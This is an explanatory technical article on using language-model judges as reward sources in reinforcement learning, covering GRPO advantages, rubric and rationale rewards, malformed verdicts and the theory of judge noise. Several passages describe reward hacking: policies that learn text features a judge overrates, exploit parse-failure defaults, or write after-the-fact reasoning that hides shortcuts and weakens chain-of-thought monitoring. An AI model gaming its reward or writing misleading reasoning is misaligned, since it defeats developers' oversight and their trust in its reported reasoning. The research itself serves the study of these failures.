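# Language Models as Judges in Reinforcement Learning: Judge Noise and Its Effect on Training

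## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models after the much longer phase of training on text, to improve reasoning, coding and the handling of users' requests. In mathematics, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with an answer key. Many other tasks have no such program, so developers often use a second language model, the judge, which receives the policy's output together with instructions and returns a verdict.

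A judge can give the same text different verdicts on different calls, and it makes some errors every time it judges a certain kind of text. Both kinds of error can reach the trained model, because the update follows the reward the judge gives, even when that differs from what the developers meant to reward. How the errors reach the model depends on how the training loop works.

### The training loop

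Much of the work on judge rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*.

1. The training program draws a batch of problems, and the policy writes several responses to each. The responses to one problem form a group.
2. A reward source gives every response a number.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group and converts it into an advantage, which is positive for a response that beat the group's average and negative for one that fell short.
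4. The optimizer changes the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. The next round starts from the updated policy.

Let μ be the mean of the rewards in a group and σ their standard deviation. The advantage of response i, whose reward is r_i, is that reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

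Suppose a model gives eight responses to one problem, four right and four wrong, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one of the eight is right, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the right response gets about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a right response much more strongly when few of the others are right.

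If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from such a group, which is one reason many recipes use problems that the policy solves only some of the time.

The formula uses only differences within the group, so a judge that marks all eight responses too high by the same amount does no harm. A single wrong verdict, however, moves the mean and so shifts the advantage of every response in the group. The basic version of GRPO also gives every token (word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so when a solution ends in a wrong answer, training makes its sound steps less likely along with the faulty one.

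The full objective also includes a clipping rule, which limits how much the optimizer can gain by changing a token's probability in one update, and a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops the division by the standard deviation, which would change the ±1 in the first example to ±0.5.

### Three sources of reward

The loop accepts any number as a reward. What produces the number differs a good deal.

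An answer checker is a program that usually extracts the final answer, normalizes it, and tests it against a reference by string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic comparison (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). For code, the program runs unit tests. Checkers are inexpensive and need no human annotator, but they can be too strict, as when a string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept on average only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers.

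A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single score. Developers train it beforehand, typically on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one for helpfulness. To label each training pair, the developers queried an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, four times with the two responses in random order, averaged the four judgments, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs. This reward model therefore also depends on a judge, but averaging reduced the variation in the judge's verdicts before the policy was trained on the reward model's scores. Such models have a known weakness, which is that their scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. This matters little under GRPO, which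 compares only scores for the same prompt.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions and writes out its verdict, which a program then parses. Developers can change what it rewards by editing the prompt. The instructions often contain a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the standard conversion into a reward. For each criterion k, with weight w_k, the judge returns a verdict z_k of True or False, and the reward is

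$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k=\text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 for True and 0 for False. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and 2 for plain language, and takes off 4 for a dangerous dose. The positive weights add up to 10. A response that meets the first two criteria and avoids the dangerous dose earns 0.8. If the judge wrongly finds a dangerous dose in it, the reward falls to 0.4, and one mistaken True has halved it.

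The three categories overlap. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* learned from labels produced by a correctness rule, and some developers now also train their judges by reinforcement learning.

### When a judge is needed, and what it costs

Free-form answers are the simplest case because a reference answer exists. A correct response can be worded in too many ways for string rules to catch, as the low acceptance rates in science suggest, but a judge can compare its meaning with the reference. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to check because no final value shows whether the argument holds. A proof in a formal language such as Lean can be checked mechanically, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the check covers only the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. Open-ended work such as medical advice or creative writing may have no reference answer.

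An answer checker doesn't assess the quality of the reasoning. It gives full marks to a correct answer reached by bad steps, and zero to a nearly complete solution with a slip in the last line. Rewarding good reasoning requires something that can evaluate the steps, usually a language model. A graded score could also provide some signal when every final answer in a group is wrong and a checker returns eight zeros. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, give this as one reason not to rely on the answer key alone.

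Scoring responses with a judge takes computation at every step of training. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, the first stage described in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses in total. Rule-based checks on that many responses take little computation, but a judge that marked ten criteria per response in separate calls would have had to produce about 53 million verdicts.

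In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the baseline judge, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, gives its verdict on each criterion in a separate call. Comparing responses with each other takes more compute. *Focal Reward* (2026) calls the judge on every pair of responses in a group, in both orders, so that any preference for the first position averages out. That takes 56 calls for a group of eight and 240 for a group of sixteen. The strongest judges write long critiques, and developers sample several critiques per answer. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, such judges account for a large share of the cost of each training step.

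Some judge designs use less compute. Zhang and colleagues tested a protocol that puts all criteria into a single call. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the written verdict with a probe, a simple linear classifier on top of a frozen model, which outputs the probability that a response meets the criterion. Agnihotri and Kapoor also take a probability from a single pass through the model, without generating text. However, these designs may make different errors from the judges they replace.

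### Scoring the answer and scoring the rationale

The choice of scorer is easy to confuse with the choice of which part of the output to score. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a rationale reward depends on how a judge scores the quality of the chain of thought before the answer. A judge can supply either reward. When it compares a final answer with a reference, it does the same job as an answer checker but accepts more variation in wording.

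*Teach-to-Reason* (2026) gives a clear example of a rationale reward, because its judge assesses only how the policy argued for an answer that is already known. The judge receives a chest X-ray report, an exam question about it, the official correct answer and two candidate chains of thought. It must pick the better chain, with no ties, on criteria that include correct reasoning, internal consistency and support for the answer. The training program puts the two candidates in the prompt in random order and turns the valid verdicts into a score.

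*DeepSeek-R1* applied its helpfulness and safety rewards to different parts of the response. The helpfulness reward covered only the final summary that a user would read, to minimize interference with the underlying reasoning. The safety reward covered the entire response, including the reasoning.

Grading an answer against a reference is easier and better defined than grading an argument, so error rates measured on the first task may not apply to the second.

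### Judge noise and systematic error

Judge noise is random variation in the verdict on the same text. Its most obvious cause is random sampling. The judge in *Teach-to-Reason* runs at a temperature of 0.7, so it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Two calls on the same pair of rationales can therefore produce different winners. Zhang and colleagues measure this variation by submitting each response and criterion to the judge five times and computing the share of verdict pairs that agree. Four Trues and one False, for instance, give agreement in six of the ten possible pairs, or 60%.

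A systematic error recurs whenever the question or the response has a particular feature. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon. Averaging a hundred verdicts from such a judge doesn't remove the error. A policy can also reward hack by learning to produce the feature, which raises its reward without improving its work.

Errors can also come from the program that interprets the judge's verdict. On yes/no tasks, *Teach-to-Reason* counts a verdict that breaks the required format as "yes" unless it contains a tagged "no". A response that reliably led the judge to break the format would therefore tend to pass.

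A judge's verdicts can be repeatable without being accurate, since it can return the same wrong verdict on a text five times out of five. Not every repeatable mistake has a trigger that a policy could find. For this reason, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, the error doesn't otherwise depend on the question or the response. An error can therefore be random across texts even if the judge repeats it on every call for the same text.

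A judge can err by rewarding a wrong response (a false positive) or by failing to reward a correct one (a false negative). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that get rewarded, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that do not. Much of the theory of noisy rewards is based on J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates. With a rubric, the same definitions apply to each criterion.

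Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what the developers intended to reward. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps. Giving it full marks is right under an outcome reward, but it is a false positive if the developers wanted to reward valid reasoning.

### History

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators compared responses, and developers trained a scalar reward model on the comparisons, then trained the policy against that model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of written principles and a model's own feedback in place of human labels for harm. They hoped to scale up supervision by having AI systems help supervise other AI systems, and to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changed. They also wanted an assistant that explained its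 objections to a harmful request instead of evading it, and principles that outsiders could inspect.

Language models came into use as general judges a year later, in evaluation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared strong models' verdicts on chatbot answers with preferences from 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. The models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The result gave model judges credibility, but it covered only preferences between chat answers in a fixed set of texts. When the texts are fixed, a judge's random errors average out over many questions, but in training the policy changes in response to the verdicts and produces more of whatever the judge overrates.

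GRPO followed in 2024. Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm until then, needs a value model, a second network of about the policy's size that estimates how much reward to expect. Shao and colleagues saved memory and computation by dropping the value model and using the group's average reward as the baseline. They worried that the learned reward model that supplied their rewards would become less reliable as the policy improved, so they tried retraining it during the run on fresh samples mixed with 10% of older data.

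*DeepSeek-R1* kept the algorithm but dropped the learned reward for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on two rule-based rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided neural reward models because they had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes substantial computation and the extra machinery complicates the pipeline. A ready-made prompted judge largely avoids the retraining problem but is still open to reward hacking.

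The final DeepSeek-R1 did use reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage. The developers limited their use because they found that longer training on that signal may lead to reward hacking.

By 2026 judges had become an ordinary part of training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods that build on explicit written criteria. Fifteen of them date from 2026, and nine use GRPO or an extension of it. The list covers published methods rather than training runs, but developers of large models report the same shift. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges using rubrics and trains on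 judging alongside its other tasks. DeepSeek had kept neural rewards out of reasoning in January 2025, but by the middle of 2026 it was using its own policy as a judge for hard-to-verify tasks.

Agnihotri and Kapoor list similar arrangements at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Kimi K2 ranks its own outputs by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and then runs the candidates through a tournament. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that none of these developers reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, for example, whether about 80% of responses that score 0.8 are correct.

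## Ways of scoring a chain of thought

Outcome reward scores a flawed derivation as highly as a sound one if both reach the right answer. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses to a geometry problem about a telescopic door made of small rhombuses. One divides the door's width, 8.0, by the side length, 0.4, and answers 20. The other also gets 20, but then wrongly halves it to 10, adds 1, and ends by stating that the correct number should be 20. An answer checker gives both full marks, so training reinforces the halving and the unexplained jump to 20 as strongly as the correct derivation.

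Jia and colleagues also measured how common such contradictions are. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, and had a separate judge compare the conclusion its reasoning implied with its final answer. Before training, the model gave a right answer that contradicted its own reasoning on 3.8% of test questions. After training on outcome reward alone, the figure was 6.7%. Accuracy had risen by 4.7 points, but the share of questions with a right answer and reasoning that agreed with it had risen by only 1.8. (In a manual check of 100 verdicts, the judge caught over 85% of the contradictions, and over 90% of its flags were right.)

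The simplest remedy is to ask a judge to assess the reasoning as a whole. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Judge Before Answer* for questions that contain a false premise about an image, rewarding coherent reasoning and penalizing flawed reasoning. When Jia and colleagues tried a judge without a problem-specific checklist, the share of right answers with matching reasoning rose from 47.1% to 49.4%, but accuracy fell from 53.8% to 53.1%. Most published designs therefore ask the judge a narrower question.

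### Checklists

*AutoRubric* builds a checklist for each problem out of the policy's own successes. A lightly trained version of the policy attempts the problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, a larger text model compares them and writes down the steps they share, on the theory that a step common to many successful attempts is probably needed and a rare one is probably a detour. The average checklist has about 3.5 checkpoints. During training, a smaller judge receives the problem text, the policy's reasoning and the checkpoints, but not the image, and marks every checkpoint in a single call. With M checkpoints, the rationale reward is the fraction satisfied:

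$$r_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}[\text{checkpoint } j \text{ satisfied}]$$

Accuracy was 55.3% with this reward added to the outcome reward, compared with 53.8% for the outcome reward alone. The share of right answers with matching reasoning was 53.2%, compared with 47.1%, so most of the benefit was in agreement between reasoning and answer. Adding the reward made each training step take about 40% longer.

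Only 67% of the training problems got a checklist. Those without one are mainly problems the policy solved in at most three of eight attempts, where partial credit would help most. A valid but unusual solution can miss checkpoints that the common solution meets. The judge's prompt allows explanations to be implied but requires calculations to be written out. This favors writing more down, and the trained policy did write longer responses than the one trained on outcome reward.

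A fixed checklist also becomes less useful once every response satisfies its checkpoints, because they no longer separate good responses from bad. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write new criteria throughout training. The policy solves the problem under one prompt, and under another it reads the problem and one of its solutions and proposes 5 to 15 criteria. Each criterion is worth up to 5 points if it describes a merit, or down to −5 if it describes a flaw. A frozen 4-billion-parameter judge then receives the question, the response and the criteria, but not the answer key, and marks each criterion True or False.

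The answer key decides which criteria count. Over the eight responses sampled for a problem, the training program computes the correlation between satisfying the criterion and answering correctly. It keeps the criterion only if the correlation exceeds 0.2 and the responses don't all get the same verdict. If z_k is 1 when a response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and s_k is the criterion's points, the rationale reward is

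$$r_{\text{cot}} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad S = \sum_{k\ \text{kept}} z_k s_k$$

where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that the kept criteria allow. In one example from the paper, about counting years made of four consecutive digits, the policy proposed three merits worth 3 points each and two flaws worth −4 and −2. If all five criteria pass the test, S can run from −6 to 9. A response with two of the merits and the smaller flaw totals 4 and scores 10/15, or about 0.67.

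Eight responses give only a rough estimate of a correlation. Suppose four of the eight are right, and a criterion unrelated to correctness also holds for four of the eight. The criterion passes if at least three of the responses it holds for are right, which has a 17 in 70 (24%) chance of happening. Useless criteria will therefore pass regularly, though different ones will pass on each problem. The filter also can't work on a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because nothing correlates with a constant, so such a group gets no rationale reward from this method.

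Sheng and colleagues removed the outcome reward and trained on the rationale reward alone. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks still improved, whereas training on random scores between 0 and 1 brought no improvement and a sudden drop at around 200 steps. This is good evidence that the criteria carry information, but some of that information comes from the answer key, because the criteria were still chosen using it.

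The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with both rewards scored higher on six of seven benchmarks than one trained on outcome reward alone. It scored 37.5% rather than 34.8% on the 2024 AIME, and 48.8% rather than 46.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a set of medical questions it did worse, scoring 36.5% rather than 38.3%. The 4-billion-parameter policy gained less. It tied on the 2024 AIME and lost a point on a set of science questions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of 2.7 points there is weak evidence by itself.

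*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from documents. A language model turned scientific and technical papers into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy receives only the question, while the judge also receives the passage and awards each criterion between zero and its full weight. The reward is the points awarded divided by the points available, which is the standard rubric formula with partial credit. It covers the whole response, so it is only partly a rationale reward, and there is no separate outcome reward.

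Bhattarai and colleagues argue that a checklist also reduces judge noise. If the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total is divided by the effective number of criteria, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For example, three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 have an effective number of 100/38, or about 2.6. An error shared by all the criteria doesn't shrink this way.

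Llama-3.1-8B's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1% before training to 71.7% after it, but the same judge supplied the reward and graded this test, so part of the increase could come from the policy learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The outside benchmarks are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set and from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model did about as well as guessing, and some of the gain may come from handling the format better. All of these results come from a single training run.

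### Probabilities and comparisons

A judge's written Yes or No discards how close the decision was. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, recover that information from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words before it writes either. They call the result a continuous chain-of-thought reward:

$$r_{\text{CCR}} = \sigma(u)\,\mathbb{I}[\sigma(u)\ge a], \qquad u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}$$

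Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, τ is a temperature, and a is a cutoff below which the reward becomes zero. With τ = 1, σ(u) is p(Yes) divided by p(Yes) + p(No). If the judge gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No 0.2, the reward is 0.75, though that number may not be calibrated. This method needs only one pass through the judge, and scoring a sample of grade-school problems took 49 seconds, compared with 360 seconds when the same model wrote a score from 1 to 10.

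Despite its name, this reward is a poor measure of reasoning quality. The judge receives the question and the full response, including the final answer, and is prompted to assess whether the response is correct. The prompt gives it no reason to mark down the second telescopic-door response, which ends on the right number. Shen and colleagues also tested the judge on answer correctness before training, and it scored a correct response above an incorrect one in 88% of pairs on grade-school problems.

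The method needs no answer key, so it can use unlabeled problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 125-million-parameter policy reached 30.5% with outcome reward on 7,356 labeled problems, 33.1% with only the judge's reward on about 385,000 unlabeled problems, and 35.1% with both. But when Shen and colleagues checked the policy's answers against GPT-4's unverified answers to the same large set, it reached 36.0%. In this comparison, the extra problems explain the gain at least as well as the judge does. With the judge's reward alone, a 350-million-parameter policy also collapsed in one run on a second set of word problems. Adding outcome reward on labeled problems prevented the collapse.

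*Teach-to-Reason* avoids absolute scores altogether. Its judge compares the policy's rationale with ten reference rationales from a second model, the Teacher, which starts from the same weights as the policy but also receives the radiology report and the correct answer. The rationale reward is the policy's win rate:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{I}[\text{rationale } i \text{ beats reference } k], \qquad K = 10$$

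Judges may favor a rationale because of its position. Randomizing the order of the two rationales keeps this preference from consistently favoring one side, but the preference still adds noise and weakens the signal. For example, a judge that always picked the first rationale would give every rationale an expected win rate of 50%, whatever its quality. Using only ten comparisons also makes the score noisy. If the comparisons are independent, the score of a rationale with a true win rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

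With outcome reward alone, the 2-billion-parameter policy reached an average accuracy of 25.8% over six chest X-ray benchmarks. It reached 30.0% when a verdict of "acceptable" or "not acceptable" on each rationale was added, and 37.9% at the end of training with comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the averages were 34.4%, 34.8% and 39.9%. Comparisons work only against a suitable opponent. When the developers trained the smaller policy against a fixed, much stronger Teacher, it almost never won, so the reward stayed near zero and average accuracy ended at 27%, compared with 33% against the untrained Teacher.

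### Adding the rationale reward to the outcome reward

A rationale reward brings the risk that a well-written wrong answer will beat a badly explained right one. *AutoRubric* combines the two rewards as a weighted average. Let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q the rationale score between 0 and 1, and w the rationale weight:

$$r = (1-w)\,a + w\,q$$

A right answer with the worst possible rationale (q = 0) earns 1 − w, and a wrong answer with a perfect rationale (q = 1) earns w. To keep wrong answers from outscoring right ones, the rationale weight w must be at most one half, or below one half to rule out ties as well. At w = 0.3, right answers earn between 0.7 and 1 and wrong ones between 0 and 0.3. At w = 0.6, a wrong answer with a perfect rationale earns 0.6, while a right answer with the worst possible rationale earns 0.4.

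For other scales, the largest possible difference in rationale reward must stay below the difference in outcome reward between a right and a wrong answer. Sheng and colleagues give +1 or −1 for the answer and a rationale reward of up to 1, which satisfies this rule because the outcome rewards differ by 2. *Teach-to-Reason* tested simply adding the two rewards as an alternative to its own method, and in that version the largest rationale difference equals the outcome difference.

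| Combination | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, rationale weight w | 1 − w to 1 | 0 to w |
| Sheng and colleagues | 1 to 2 | −1 to 0 |
| *Teach-to-Reason*, plain addition | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |

GRPO can penalize a right answer even when every right answer earns more than every wrong one, because it compares each reward with the group's average. For example, suppose w = 0.4 and a group has eight responses. Six are right with perfect rationales and earn 1, one is right with a rationale score of 0 and earns 0.6, and one is wrong and earns 0. The average is 0.825, so the right answer that earned 0.6 has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

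To rule this out, consider the worst case in a group of G responses. All but one are right, one of the right responses has q = 0, and every other response has q = 1, including the wrong one. The weak right response earns 1 − w, and its advantage is positive only if

$$1-w > \frac{(G-2) + (1-w) + w}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}$$

which means w < 1/G. The opposite case, with a single right response and a wrong one that has a perfect rationale, gives the same limit. So in a group of eight the rationale weight has to stay below one eighth before every right answer in a mixed group is sure of a positive advantage, and every wrong answer of a negative one. (Separate normalization of the two rewards changes this limit.) Some developers may prefer to exceed it, since discouraging a right answer with terrible reasoning can be just what they want.

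In a uniform group, the weight w makes no difference. The outcome reward is the same for every response, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels w. Suppose eight right responses all deserve full marks for reasoning, but the judge fails to credit one checkpoint in one of them. That response gets an advantage of −2.65 whether w is 0.5 or 0.01. A small weight therefore protects only mixed groups from the judge's errors, unless the recipe drops the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

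*Teach-to-Reason* treats the two kinds of group separately. In a mixed group, the correctness of the answer alone determines the sign of a response's advantage, and the win rate only changes its size. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, with win rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each starts with an advantage of +0.5, since this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The program standardizes the win rates among the correct responses, scales them so that the lowest removes at most 90% of its response's starting advantage, and adds them to the starting advantages. The results are 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, all still positive.

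In a uniform group, the program looks for a split in which the low scorers' win rates add up to less than 30% of the high scorers' total. If it finds one, it reinforces the high scorers and discourages the low ones. Otherwise it leaves the group out. Most of the improvement over outcome reward came from this handling of uniform groups. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, uniform-group handling alone averaged 37.1% over the six benchmarks, compared with 34.3% for plain addition, 27.6% for the adjustment within mixed groups alone, and 25.8% for outcome reward. The full method averaged 36.1% over its three training stages, so these results don't show that adjusting mixed groups adds anything once uniform groups provide a training signal.

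Shen and colleagues combine training losses instead of rewards. An answer checker scores responses to labeled problems, the judge scores responses to unlabeled ones, and the optimizer minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. Each response receives only one of the two rewards, so changing the loss weights can't stop the judge from scoring a wrong answer above a right one on an unlabeled problem. Training on the labeled problems can counteract the effect of such errors on the policy only through the model parameters it uses for both kinds of problem.

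### Malformed verdicts

A judge sometimes returns text that the program can't parse, and the program must still handle the response being judged. *Teach-to-Reason* defaults to "yes" unless it finds a tagged "no", both when grading open-ended answers and in the "acceptable" verdicts of its comparison run. Bhattarai and colleagues give the response a score of zero.

If parsing fails on a share m of responses regardless of their quality, the two rules do equal damage in opposite directions. Let f and n be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates on verdicts that do parse. Falling back to "yes" gives a false-positive rate of (1 − m)f + m and a false-negative rate of (1 − m)n. In a yes/no task, falling back to zero moves the extra m to the false negatives. In both cases J, the share of the true reward gap that survives, becomes

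$$J' = (1-m)(1-f-n)$$

If 5% of verdicts are malformed and both error rates are 10%, J falls from 0.80 to 0.76 under either rule. The "yes" rule has 14.5% false positives and 9.5% false negatives, and the zero rule has the reverse.

Parsing failures probably depend on the text. Very long responses or ones full of brackets and tags may well cause more of them. Under the "yes" rule, training then pushes the policy toward such text. Under the zero rule, the policy learns to avoid text that causes parsing failures, even if the content is good, and a response that deserved 0.8 on a graded rubric gets zero. The zero rule seems safer, since it gives the policy no incentive to cause parsing failures. But it can also make the training curve overstate how much the answers improved. Bhattarai and colleagues report that zero-reward outcomes became steadily rarer during training, which could mean better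 answers, fewer parsing failures or both.

*Teach-to-Reason* uses a third rule for its pairwise comparisons, which is to discard malformed verdicts. If failures are random, this doesn't bias the win rate, but it makes it noisier because fewer comparisons remain. If failures are more common in comparisons that the policy would have lost, the win rate comes out too high. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by using a probability, which is always available, instead of a verdict that has to be parsed.

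### Whether the text caused the answer

All of these judges receive only text, which doesn't show whether the written steps produced the answer. A policy could reach an answer through a shortcut and then write a sound derivation that leads to it. That derivation would satisfy the checkpoints, win the comparisons and agree with the final answer. The contradictions that Jia and colleagues counted reveal only unfaithful reasoning that leaves a visible mismatch, so fewer contradictions could mean better reasoning or text that hides the same shortcuts better.

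The Teacher in *Teach-to-Reason*, for example, writes its rationales with the correct answer already in the prompt. The judge is instructed to consider, among other things, whether a rationale sounds as if it came from reading the X-ray rather than quoting the report. Training therefore rewards the Teacher for making these after-the-fact explanations look like reasoning that led to the answer, and the policy then competes against them.

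*Teach-to-Reason* also tested how useful rationales were for training other models. Identical student models were trained on 20,000 responses from each method. Students of the comparison-trained policy averaged 34.6%, against 25.6% for students of the policy trained on outcome reward. This test doesn't depend on a judge's taste in rationales. But the responses included final answers, and the comparison-trained policy's answers were more often right, so the students may have learned from the answers. Even without that problem, a rationale that teaches well may not have determined the original answer. Testing that requires an intervention, such as altering a step and checking whether the answer changes.

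*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) counts why a model gave an answer among the things people hope to learn from its chain of thought. Rewarding how the reasoning reads may weaken that evidence, because the policy can learn to write what the judge approves of without changing how it chooses answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of the chain of thought into grading among the possible causes of such a loss of monitorability, and a rationale reward deliberately includes the chain of thought in grading.

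## What theory predicts about a noisy judge

Every scoring method described so far relies on a judge that is sometimes wrong. In simple cases, a few lines of algebra show how much of the intended reward remains despite the judge's errors.

### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Take a judge that gives 1 to a response it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. Let r be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward the judge gives. The judge accepts wrong responses at a rate a (the false-positive rate) and rejects correct ones at a rate b (the false-negative rate). Suppose both rates depend only on whether the response is correct. A wrong response then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so

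$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = a + J r, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. If the policy's true pass rate on the problem is p, the mean of a large group is a + Jp. The constant a appears in both the mean and every expected reward, so it cancels. On average, a correct response ends up J(1 − p) above the mean and a wrong one Jp below it, compared with 1 − p and p under a perfect judge. As long as J is positive, the judge's errors shrink the expected signal by the factor J but don't change its direction.

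In statistics, J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate. The same algebra applies to rationales if r represents whether the reasoning is sound.

As a realistic example, Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that graded answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that such errors multiply the expected gradient by exactly J in Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation. Training with this judge would therefore roughly halve the expected gradient.

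Standard GRPO is more complicated because the errors also change the standard deviation. With μ̃ as the mean of the judge's rewards, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong response is

$$\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \tilde\sigma = \sqrt{\tilde\mu(1-\tilde\mu)}, \qquad \tilde\mu = a + Jp$$

With a perfect judge the difference is 1/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)), so the fraction that remains with a noisy judge is Jσ/σ̃. The table shows values calculated from these formulas for the MATH-500 judge with large groups. They were not measured in training.

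| True pass rate | Gap, perfect judge | Gap, this judge | Share surviving | Rewarded answers that are wrong | Unrewarded answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.03 | 31% | 78% | 3% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.02 | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.23 | 37% | 4% | 69% |

On the hard problem, most of the answers that training reinforces are wrong, because there are nine times as many wrong answers as right ones. The policy should still improve on average, since each right answer is more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one.

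The signal from a small group is much less reliable than these averages suggest. If one response in a group of eight is right, this judge accepts an average of 2.4 of the seven wrong ones, and it judges all eight correctly only about 5% of the time. A single update on a hard problem is therefore mostly noise, and the predicted improvement appears only over many updates.

### Learning, drift and collapse

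*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation from one update to a whole training run. It treats each problem as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, some right and some wrong. The simplest version has one of each, and a single log-odds score in the policy sets the pass rate p.

The expected update raises that score by the learning rate η, times p(1 − p), times the gap J/σ̃. A small change in the score then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

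$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of the pass rate. If J is above 0, the pass rate climbs toward 100%. If J is 0, it drifts randomly with the samples drawn. If J is below 0, it falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow the policy down but don't change where it ends up. When they added known errors to the rewards for a coding task, they found the predicted change of direction around J = 0.

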